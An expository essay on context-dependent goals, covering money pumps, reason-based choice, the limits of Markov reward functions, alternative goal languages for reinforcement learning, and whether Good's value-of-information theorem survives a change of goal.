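Their standard example of a context-dependent goal is to get an outcome equal to one's action, called a fixed point. Suppose actions and outcomes are real numbers, and p maps each action to its outcome. If p(x) = x, choosing 3 produces 3, and every number meets the goal. If p(x) = −x, choosing 3 produces −3, and only 0 meets the goal. The good outcomes differ even though every real number is available under both maps. By contrast, an agent that maximises the outcome judges outcomes the same way under both maps. If actions run only from −5 to 5, it wants the outcome 5 in both cases, and gets it by choosing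 5 under the first map and −5 under the second.

Honesty can be context-dependent in the same way. Suppose honest work pays $50 and fraud pays $100. Someone who cares only about money wants the $100, while an honest person settles for $50. If the payments are swapped, the same amounts are available, but now the honest person wants $100 too. Hedges and colleagues also describe someone who stays honest unless fraud would pay more than a threshold. If that threshold were $80, he would take the $100 in the first case.

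Some goals that change with the menu do not count as context-dependent under this definition. A diner who always orders the second most expensive wine will choose the $30 bottle from a list priced at $20, $30 and $40. If the restaurant adds a $50 bottle, she switches to the $40 one. No fixed ranking of the bottles explains both choices, but her goal is still context-independent because it depends only on which prices are available.

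A theorist could reproduce these choices, like any record of choices, with utilities of 1 and 0. Hedges and colleagues accept this, but point out that the theorist then has to work out which outcomes are good before the agent can maximise anything, and has to do so again for each new decision. A rule such as "rule out dishonest actions, then take the most money" can be applied to new decisions unchanged. Their framework therefore describes how some people decide more faithfully. But each φ is fixed, so if the traveller has one goal at the airport and another at home, she needs two such functions, and a further theory has to explain which one she uses where.

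### What makes a goal active

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a theory of this kind. They assume that people see each option as a bundle of properties and consider only the properties that motivate them in the context. Their model has two parts. One is a function M that assigns to each context K the set of properties that matter there, M(K). The other is a ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context. If P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, the person sees x as

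P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which means the properties that x has and that also matter in K. She then chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest.

One of their examples is William, a dinner guest who likes large fruit but thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. Politeness normally matters more to him than size. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes William forget his manners, and he takes the banana. His ranking of bundles has not changed, but he no longer considers whether a fruit is the last of its kind.

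Like Sen's guest who leaves the last apple, another guest, Pauline, always considers politeness, so she takes a small apple from either basket. Dietrich and List suggest that cases like Pauline's, where a person consistently cares about how an option relates to its context, are often sophisticated, whereas cases like William's, where the context changes what the person cares about, more often involve limited rationality. This distinction helps in judging people whose choices seem to follow different goals. For example, a traveller who forgets about money when she sees an insurance desk is more like William than Pauline.

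But observers cannot always tell the two apart. Someone who always picks the option closest to what she already has may care about avoiding change, or she may have a different target each time without realising that her current situation has set it. Dietrich and List suggest using people's own reports or brain data to help decide between such explanations.

The model also limits when a theorist can say that someone's goal has changed. If two contexts have all the same properties, the same properties of the options must matter in both. A theorist who says that John's goal changed between two evenings in Las Vegas must therefore identify a difference between the evenings, such as whether he had a bed.

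Dietrich and List prove that, for a given list of properties, a person's choices fit the model if and only if they meet two conditions. She must treat options with the same properties alike. She must also choose an available bundle if she has, on some occasion, chosen it over or alongside each of the other available bundles. The model can therefore be wrong, but only if the theorist keeps the list short. If the list includes properties such as "being this fruit in this basket", any choices will fit, which is the same problem redescribing outcomes creates for expected utility.

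With a sensible list, the model can predict choices among options the person has never seen. If Bonnie has always taken the largest fruit, the model predicts that she will take the largest mango from her first basket of mangoes. The model does not address whether William ought to have resisted the smell of chocolate.

### Paying to go round in a circle

If people can rationally compare options by a different goal each time, their preferences may run in a circle. The money pump, the usual argument for transitivity, then applies to them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected-utility theory.

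| | Monthly rent | Commute | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Street | $1,200 | 35 minutes | 70 m² |
| Bridge Road | $900 | 50 minutes | 55 m² |
| Canal Court | $1,050 | 20 minutes | 40 m² |

When she compares two of the three flats, her active goal is the one on which they differ most, relative to the range across all three. She holds the lease on Ash Street, and a letting agent charges $50 for each swap.

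| Swap | Active goal | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Street to Bridge Road | Low rent | $300 a month | 15 minutes, 15 m² |
| Bridge Road to Canal Court | Short commute | 30 minutes | $150 a month, 15 m² |
| Canal Court to Ash Street | Space | 30 m² | $150 a month, 15 minutes |

After three swaps in one afternoon, she is back in Ash Street and $150 poorer, although each swap was rational relative to the goal she had at the time. This could not happen if she put a fixed value on each dollar of rent, minute of travel and square metre. The changes in rent, commute and space each add up to zero over the three swaps, so at fixed values the swaps would be worth zero in total, and at least one of them would not be worth $50.

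Not every change of goal exposes people to this kind of loss. Someone who pays to swap her sunglasses for a raincoat when it rains, and pays again to swap back when it stops, also ends up with what she started with and less money, but she stayed dry in between. John's needs also changed once he had a bed. The tenant's needs, however, stay the same all afternoon, and only the pair of flats she is comparing changes. Money pumps are therefore a problem mainly for goals that become active because of the options on offer or the way someone presents them.

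### Foresight, resolve and limits on goals

One reply is that the tenant should look ahead. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard pump works only on someone who treats each choice as her last. Suppose the tenant knows about all three offers and knows that refusing one ends the series. If she took Canal Court, she would then pay to return to Ash Street. So the second offer is a choice between keeping Bridge Road, having paid $50, and returning to Ash Street, having paid $150. Low rent is her active goal when she compares those two flats, so she keeps Bridge Road. She pays one fee and gets a flat she prefers to the one she had.

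The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent enough exploiter can still make money from someone who reasons backwards in this way. Critics replied that such reasoning requires her to trust that she will choose rationally later, even after she has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which the choice she reaches by this reasoning always ends the series.

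A pump of this kind could work on the tenant through a series of three offers. She lives in Ash Street, and the agent first offers to let her stay there for good if she pays him $50. If she refuses, he will offer her Canal Court for free, and if she refuses that, Bridge Road for free. Accepting any offer ends the series. If she reached the last offer, she would take Bridge Road over Ash Street for the lower rent. Refusing Canal Court would therefore lead to Bridge Road, so she would accept Canal Court for its shorter commute. Refusing the first offer would then lead to Canal Court, so she pays the $50 to stay in Ash Street for the extra space. She could have stayed there for free by refusing all three offers.

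Kim can reply that a tenant who sees the whole series is no longer comparing two flats at a time. She is deciding how to evaluate flats, and she can adopt one goal for the whole series. He cites an experiment by Chu and Chu in which preference reversals disappeared when the experimenters put people through a money pump. This reply works, but only because the tenant now judges several choices by the same standard, which the orthodox theory already required.

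Another reply is resolute choice, where the tenant could decide at the start to take Bridge Road and refuse every later offer. But when the agent offers her Canal Court, a short commute becomes her active goal, and sticking to her decision is as hard to justify as it was for Bratman's pianist. Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice as a way out of money pumps.

A simpler rule, never to return to a flat she has left, stops her from going round in a circle but can still leave her worse off. She would move from Ash Street to Bridge Road to Canal Court and stop there, having spent $100 to end up in a flat she likes less than the one she started with.

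Limiting which goals she may adopt is more promising. Dietrich and List's constraint is too weak for this, because the choice between Ash Street and Bridge Road offers different flats from the choice between Bridge Road and Canal Court. Kim's third-order standard would rule out her behaviour, but he doubts that people must always meet it, and suspects that it depends on how the decisions are related. The tenant's case suggests one relation that matters. When one choice determines what she can exchange in the next, and her needs have not changed, she should make the same trade-offs in both. This requires her to think about three flats and three goals, not every possible state of the world. The rule lets her care most about rent, travel or space, but not switch between them at each offer.

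Rabinowicz questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational, since his money pump needs an unusually persistent exploiter, and most tenants will never meet one. But this tenant has a problem even without the letting agent. If all three flats are available at once, whichever she picks, she would choose another over it in a direct comparison. She cannot settle on a flat until she decides how much rent, travel and space matter to her when she considers all three flats together.

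## Whether a reward function can express goals that change with context

Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually start from a single standard for judging outcomes, like the one the tenant needed before she could choose among the three flats. At each step, the agent is in some state, its current situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how desirable that step was in itself, and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its state, or its whole history, to an action. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, distinguishes the reward for a step from its value, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. Grinding coffee beans may bring no reward, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

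Most designers also discount later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising total reward. This resembles the claim that utilities already cover goals, but a utility function can depend on a whole history, whereas a Markov reward depends only on the present state and action.

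A Markov reward function can express some goals that change with context. If the state records whether John has a bed, his designer can reward him for reaching $80 when he has no bed and for every dollar when he has a bed. Such goals are harder to express when the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another.

### Two corridors

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice might specify the task by dividing Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, by ranking the policies, or by ranking the sequences of states and actions that could result. They prove that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express.

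Suppose a delivery robot shuttles between corridor A and corridor B, and can keep left or right in each. People need to know where to walk, so the robot should keep to the same side in both corridors, but either side will do. (Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, where the agent has to take a different action in each state.) Let a(left) be the reward for keeping left in corridor A, and define a(right), b(left) and b(right) in the same way.

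| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both | Yes | a(left) + b(left) |
| Right in both | Yes | a(right) + b(right) |
| Left in A, right in B | No | a(left) + b(right) |
| Right in A, left in B | No | a(right) + b(left) |

The two acceptable policies together earn the sum of all four rewards, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have a higher total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting makes one corridor count for slightly less than the other, but equally for every policy, so the two totals are still the same.

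This argument relies on the robot visiting the corridors equally often whatever it does. Abel and colleagues show that the problem remains even if its actions affect where it goes next. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state will improve it. Suppose "left in both" is best and "right in both" is slightly worse. Then switching to left in one corridor must improve "right in both", but the result is an unacceptable policy. If the two acceptable policies tie for best, going left or right is optimal in either corridor, so the unacceptable policies are just as good.

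A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can avoid the problem by giving the robot a reward of 1 each time it keeps left. "Left in both" then earns 2 per round trip, the mixed policies earn 1 and "right in both" earns 0. But if builders block the left side of corridor A, the robot can do what the designer wanted only by keeping right in both corridors. It will instead keep right in A and left in B, because that earns 1 and keeping right in both earns 0.

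Some ordinary tasks have the same structure. DeepMind (2021) gives the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make exactly those two policies best. Markov reward also fails in a different way when an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state the agent never reaches, because both lead to the same behaviour and so earn the same reward.

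Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. For a given task and environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to express a goal that would be easy to express for any one of them.

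### What memory adds and what it costs

The robot's problem is solved if its state includes the side it used last. The designer can then give it a reward of 1 whenever it keeps to the same side as before. After the first corridor, both acceptable policies earn 1 every time and both unacceptable ones earn 0. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, show that a simple procedure for constructing states solves such cases.

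Remembering one side adds few states, but the number can grow quickly when there is more to remember. Suppose the robot works in many buildings and should keep to whichever side it first used in each. For every building, it has to remember "left", "right" or "not yet visited". That makes 3 possible memories for one building, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. An agent that treated each combination as a separate state could never learn what to do in all of them. Only the entry for the current building matters at any moment, so an agent that looked up just that entry would have a much easier task. But someone has to notice this and design the memory to work that way.

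The agent could instead remember everything, but even with two choices per corridor, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 corridors. Unlimited memory also makes the reward hypothesis much less informative, because a designer could take any policy and give the agent 1 for each step that follows it and 0 otherwise. This is like assigning a utility of 1 to whatever an agent chose. Whether a reward can express a goal is therefore a substantial question only once we have decided what the state includes.

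### The condition that Markov rewards add

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences among lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the agent always prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy produces.

If these preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. The designer can then set the reward for each new step equal to the amount it adds to utility:

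reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so they express the agent's preferences perfectly. However, they may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences also have to satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for every step t and any two continuations A and B,

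u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on what follows it. An earlier step can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it.

The axiom itself refers only to preferences. Suppose γ(t) is 1, t is a day's wait, and a coin toss will decide whether someone goes to a concert or for a walk. She could have to wait only if she gets the concert, or only if she gets the walk. The chance of a wait is the same either way, and the axiom requires her to be indifferent between these two arrangements, even if she much prefers the concert.

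Most of the proof takes one line. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

so the designer can use u(t) as the reward for step t. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and a factor of 0 means that nothing afterwards counts, as at the end of a game.

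The corridor robot violates the fifth axiom. After keeping left in corridor A, it should prefer left to right in corridor B. Since γ cannot be negative, the axiom then requires u(left in B) > u(right in B). After keeping right in corridor A, it should prefer right, which requires the opposite. The commuter who wants variety has the same problem if she prefers the bus after a day of driving and the car after a day on the bus. A reward function can express both goals if the state records the previous choice.

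### Goals that memory cannot repair

Some goals violate the independence axiom, and memory does not help with those. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when an agent must maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi company wants the quickest trips it can get with an average collision risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The motorway takes 20 minutes with a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the back road takes 30 minutes with no risk. The motorway exceeds the limit, so the company chooses the back road. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the taxi makes the trip or stays parked. The average risk of choosing the motorway falls to 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit, so the company now chooses the motorway. Mixing both routes with the same third option has reversed its preference, which violates independence. The taxi's past is the same in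 both cases, so recording more of it would change nothing.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, focus on completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two histories. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may likewise be comparable only for a particular purpose. If so, a designer who writes a single reward function has to make a comparison that has no answer outside a context. This is close to Kim's view that a goal determines how much of one value to give up for another. A designer could still write a separate reward function for each purpose.

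A designer can also give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies (policies without randomness). For the corridor robot, two rewards are enough. The first gives 1 for keeping left in A and 1 for keeping right in B. The second gives 1 for keeping right in A and 1 for keeping left in B. On each round trip, an acceptable policy earns 1 from each reward, while an unacceptable policy earns 2 from one and 0 from the other. The designer can therefore rule out the unacceptable policies by requiring at least 1 from each reward.

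That requirement limits averages, like the taxi company's, and has a similar weakness. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to choose between the two unacceptable policies would also average 1 on both scales, but it would never do what the designer wanted.

### Four other ways of writing a goal

A designer can make the goal an input to the policy instead of putting every goal into one reward function. This goal-conditioned policy maps the history and a current goal to an action. The corridor robot could receive "left" or "right" as its goal at the start of each shift and learn to follow either. This fits the idea of an active goal well, since the agent can hold many goals and use one at a time. But the policy does not determine which goal the agent should receive, so it does not help the traveller who buys flight insurance, whose whole difficulty was choosing between her airport goal and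 her home goal.

A reward machine gives the reward function a small memory that the designer chooses. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to take coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the robot picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a second state, in which delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. Entering the office therefore earns a reward only if the robot has already collected the coffee. The reward is not Markov in the robot's position alone, but it becomes Markov when the machine's state is included.

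Because the agent has access to the reward machine's structure, it can learn more from each experience. For example, if the robot walks into the office without coffee, it can work out what reward it would have received if it had been carrying some. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that using the structure in ways like this sped up learning. However, a reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. It could reward a robot for its tenth visit to a room, but it could not compare the number of visits to two rooms if both numbers could grow indefinitely.

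Temporal logic describes whole sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The corridor robot's goal is "always left, or always right". A sequence either satisfies such a formula or does not, and the agent tries to maximise the probability that it does. The goal is easy to write this way, but the agent gets no credit for nearly satisfying it. A robot that changed sides once in a thousand trips would fail as completely as one that changed sides on every trip.

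A designer can also write the goal as a program that produces rewards. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) represents human goals this way, and includes a behavioural experiment and a model that generates new goals as programs. *InterEvolve* (2026) uses reward programs for humanoid robots that move around while handling objects. Each program has stages, and each stage has its own reward, completion condition and, if necessary, memory. A stage can last until its condition holds, run out of time or send the robot back to an earlier stage. This resembles a plan, except that the programmer has already specified how to judge success at each stage.

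| Way of writing the goal | The corridor robot's goal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | "Left" or "right", supplied at the start of each shift | Something else has to choose the input |
| Reward machine | Record the first side used, then reward keeping to it | Cannot count without limit |
| Temporal logic | "Always left, or always right" | No credit for partial success |
| Reward program | Code that stores the first side and compares later choices with it | So flexible that general results are hard to prove |

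### Goals that no method can reliably learn

An agent may be unable to learn to achieve a goal even if the goal can be written down. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study goals in linear temporal logic, the standard temporal logic for such tasks. They call a goal learnable if some method will, in any environment, very probably find a near-optimal policy after a limited number of trials. They prove that a goal is learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it.

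Their argument is easiest to follow with two buttons. Suppose an agent wants to get home eventually. One button sometimes opens the door home, and the other sometimes opens a trapdoor with no way out. Each press works with probability p, and the agent does not know which button is which or how small p is. The chance that anything happens in N practice presses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, a thousand presses give the agent only about a 0.1% chance of learning anything. Otherwise it has to guess. If it keeps pressing, it is certain to eventually get home after a right guess or fall through the trapdoor after a wrong one. More practice would help, but for any amount of practice, a small enough p makes that practice almost useless.

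A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has to get home within 100 presses, its chance of success is at most about 0.01% whichever button it chooses, so a wrong guess barely lowers that chance. Discounting has a similar effect, because a reward that is probably a million steps away is worth very little now. The corridor robot's goal becomes learnable in this sense if it covers the next thousand trips instead of all future ones.

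The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so an agent may still learn a goal without a deadline in many environments. For example, if the agent knew that each button worked at least once in a hundred presses, it could soon learn which to use. Yang and colleagues list such assumptions about the environment as one way around their result.

### What an agent with many goals has to contain

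An agent that can pursue many goals needs to know more than which action has worked best so far. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalize this for goal-conditioned policies in *General agents contain world models*. Their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete all the steps of a repair or to find an engineer and report the fault. They assume that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

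They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The error is then at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 subgoals, and at most about 0.05 if it can handle 201. The agent's policy therefore contains a model of how its environment works, and the model has to be more accurate if the agent can pursue longer goals.

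The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot is going to try a sticky door 100 times. Before it starts, it has to choose between the goal that the door opens at most 30 times and the goal that it opens more than 30 times, and it succeeds if the goal it chose is met. If a competent robot chooses more than 30, the door probably opens on more than about 30% of tries. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows down the probability that the door opens.

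Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error also fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent whose goals involve only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of these probabilities. It can choose the action most likely to achieve its goal without revealing how likely that action is to succeed.

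The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, which rules out the trapdoor. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. This is still a stronger conclusion about the agent than Savage's theorem supports. Richens and colleagues point out that a theorist can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world.

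The result suggests that much of what an agent learns can remain useful when its goal changes with context. For example, a robot that learned how doors behave so it could deliver coffee can use the same knowledge to deliver mail.

### How a goal is written and what it means

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, organise these results using the distinction in linguistics between form and meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. For Abel and Ho, rewards are a way of writing a goal, and the goal's meaning is the preference among policies that the rewards produce. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. On this account, the theorems about Markov rewards are about which meanings Markov rewards can express.

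They overstate the 2021 theorem as saying that every environment with finitely many states has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem establishes only that some environments have such sets. In an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can express any set.

Two reward functions can express the same goal without being equally useful for learning. Suppose someone training for a marathon gives herself a point for every minute she takes off the previous day's time. She could collect points forever by alternating slow and fast days. If she also loses a point for every minute she adds, the gains and losses cancel whenever she returns to an earlier time. Abel and Ho use this example to explain a 1999 result that identifies the kind of extra reward that can encourage an agent along the way without changing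 which policy is best.

The distinction also explains why an agent cannot always combine two goals by combining the habits it has learned for each. In another of the paper's examples, a rat has learned two routes to a big cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. If the rat wants all three, averaging the routes may take it straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then look for a new route.

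Abel and Ho compare eleven languages for describing goals by what they can express and how easy they are to use. Markov rewards allow dynamic programming, an efficient method that calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Temporal logic and reward programs can express more goals than Markov rewards can. The lexicographic language, which ranks several objectives in strict order of priority, is the only one Abel and Ho mark as unable to support dynamic programming. They list the computational advantages of satisficing as unknown. They suspect that any goal related to experience expresses some kind of preference, but leave open which axioms those preferences should satisfy.

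They also suggest that someone who wants to eat out less might do better with the goal of cooking at home more, because it is easier to start planning one dish than to think of all the restaurants to avoid. At home, the two goals may lead to the same behaviour. In a hotel room without a kitchen, she can still eat out less by buying bread and cheese, but the goal of cooking at home gives her no reason to.

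## Whether theories of rational learning survive a change of goal

Someone who wants to eat out less and someone who wants to cook more may learn different things from the same week of meals. Most theories of rational learning avoid this complication by assuming that the learner's goal stays fixed while its beliefs change. A theorem about free information shows most clearly how much these theories depend on that assumption.

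### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain that "free" means without any cost, including time and missed opportunities, and that looking must not affect the events on which success depends. Good also assumes that the agent will update its probabilities in the standard way and then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

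Suppose the agent can choose an act A now or first learn which of several answers E is true. Exactly one of them is. Let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of A given E. An act's overall expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each answer, so choosing now is worth

max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

If the agent looks first, it can choose a different act for each answer, which is worth

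Σ P(E) × max over A of EU(A | E)

Let A* be the best act if we choose without looking. Whatever the answer, the best act given that answer is at least as good as A* is. If we multiply the value of each act given an answer E by P(E) and add up the results, we find that looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth more if some possible answer would make another act better than A*. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. If each American state gets the tax regime that maximizes its residents' total income, the national total is at least as high as under the best single regime.

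The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved this before Good, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that changes an agent's probabilities without making the agent certain of anything.

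Suppose John cares only about dollars and has to choose between a sure $60 and a gamble that pays $80 if a coin lands heads. Someone offers him a free tip about the coin. If the tip is right 60% of the time, the gamble is worth $48 when the tip is "heads" and $32 when it is "tails". John takes the $60 either way, so the tip neither helps nor harms him. If the tip is right 90% of the time, the gamble is worth $72 after "heads", so he gambles then and takes the $60 after "tails", which gives him $66 on average.

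### A tip that changes the goal

Suppose that hearing the tip also makes John care only about reaching $80. He will gamble whatever the tip is, because the sure $60 is not enough. The table gives his expected payoff in dollars.

| Accuracy of the tip | No tip | Tip, same goal | Tip that also changes his goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 | $60 | $40 |
| 90% | $60 | $66 | $40 |

By his earlier utility, the free tip costs him $20. The proof breaks down where it compares A* with the act the agent chooses after hearing the answer. That act is best by the agent's utility function at the time, so it cannot be worse than A* by the earlier function unless the function has changed. When Schwarz tries to rebuild the proof on firmer foundations in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, he has to assume explicitly that the agent's basic desires stay the same.

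Not every change in an active goal causes this problem. Suppose John has the utilities he had when he valued both a bed and money, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a friend can lend him a sofa. If he chooses without asking, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure $60 has 0.65. If he phones first, he can gamble when there is no sofa and take the $60 when there is one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.15 = 0.825. The call determines whether getting a bed is an active goal, but Good's theorem still applies because John only learns from the call which situation he is in, and one utility function covers both. The theorem's concern with the tip is that it changes how he values the results.

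In another of Schwarz's counterexamples, adapted from Bradley and Steele, the agent's goal stays the same. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. If she reads a free plot summary first, she will know who the villain is and will choose the biography, because the novel can no longer provide suspense. Good's proof assumes that learning the answer does not affect what an act is worth in a given state. Here, learning who the villain is makes reading the novel worth less to her, so she should refuse the summary.

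Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when learning affects neither the agent's goals nor the value of its acts. In their example, someone can glance at an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, but she can judge the direction only to within one place. Two bets cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand's position is odd-numbered, and the other pays $1 if it is even-numbered. Before she looks, each bet is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so she buys the even bet and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so she knows beforehand that looking will cost her 60 cents.

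One might object that if she knew which three numbers her evidence left open, she could work out that the hand was on the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that she cannot see well enough to know exactly which three those are. They accept that this account of perception is controversial.

### Should the agent refuse the tip?

Judged by his present utility, John should refuse any tip that is certain to change his goal, or take the $60 before hearing it. If he is unsure whether a tip will change his goal, he can weigh the risk. Suppose the tip is right 90% of the time and changes his goal with probability s. Listening is then worth 66 − 26s dollars on average, which is more than $60 if s is below about 23%.

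This calculation assumes that the present goal is the right standard. By John's later standard, refusing would be a mistake, because he would take the $60 and have no chance of reaching $80. The usual argument for the present goal is that an agent can choose only by the values it has. The same argument implies that a miser should avoid meeting poor people in case he became generous. Whether he should depends on whether becoming generous would be a kind of learning or just a change.

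Philosophers use the reflection principle to test whether an agent regards a coming change in its beliefs as rational. The principle requires the agent's present probability for an event to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, treats a violation as a sign that the agent does not regard the change as rational. Ulysses, for example, expects the Sirens' song to distort his beliefs, so his present beliefs are not an average of the ones he expects to have later. He is right not to regard that change as rational, and he doesn't have to revise his present beliefs to satisfy the principle.

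John's beliefs pass this test. The less accurate tip will change his probability for heads to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances, which average to his present 0.5. Nothing is wrong with how he learns about the coin, so a test of only his beliefs about it cannot detect the problem. Brian Skyrms used reflection to extend Good's theorem to learning that an agent cannot describe in advance, but his result also compares decisions using a single set of utilities.

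Huttegger formulates reflection for estimates of any unknown quantity as well as for probabilities, which suggests a test for goals. If $0 is worth 0 and $80 is worth 1, then $60 is worth 0.75 to John now, but he knows it will be worth nothing to him after the tip, so his valuation fails the test. A traveller who thinks there is a 75% chance that $60 is as useful to her as $80 and a 25% chance that it is useless passes, because her present estimate, also 0.75, is the average of what she might discover.

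The test makes sense only if an agent can be wrong about the worth of $60. That is plausible when its worth depends on the price of a room, but it is much less clear that an agent can be wrong about the worth of a final goal. A follower of Hume would deny that the miser's estimate of generosity could be too low, since there is no true value for him to estimate. On that view John can only prefer one goal to the other, and his preference will depend on when we ask him.

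### Axioms for reinforcement learners

Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter set out axioms for rational reinforcement learners in 2011 and extended them in 2015. They start with contracts that specify a positive or negative payoff for every possible event. A rational agent must be willing to accept or reject every contract. If it accepts two contracts, it must also accept any combination of them, scaled up or down. It must accept a contract that pays in every event. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent acts as if it assigned probabilities to events and accepted contracts with a positive expected payoff. They then apply the same reasoning to agents whose actions affect their environment.

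John violates the axioms if the payoffs are in dollars. Suppose he has $60 and no bed. He accepts a contract that pays $20 on heads and takes $60 on tails, because it gives him a 50% chance of having $80, which is enough for a room. He rejects a contract with half those payoffs, because it would leave him with $70 or $30. Neither amount buys a room, and the average is $50, less than he has now. But the axioms require him to accept half of any contract he accepts. He satisfies this requirement if the payoffs are in utility, because he then gains 0.85 or loses 0.15 from the first contract and would accept half of that too. Sunehag and Hutter's theory can therefore include a context-dependent goal, but someone has to convert the goal into utility payoffs first.

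The 2015 version also covers agents that can consider only a limited number of hypotheses. Such an agent can be optimistic, choosing the policy that would do best if its most favourable remaining hypothesis were true. Suppose John's hypotheses are that his friend always has a free sofa and that she never does. The first is more favourable, so he takes the $60 and expects a sofa. If there isn't one, he spends one night without a bed, losing 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 in expected utility, then drops that hypothesis and never repeats the mistake. An agent can learn which context it is in this way only if one of its hypotheses is correct.

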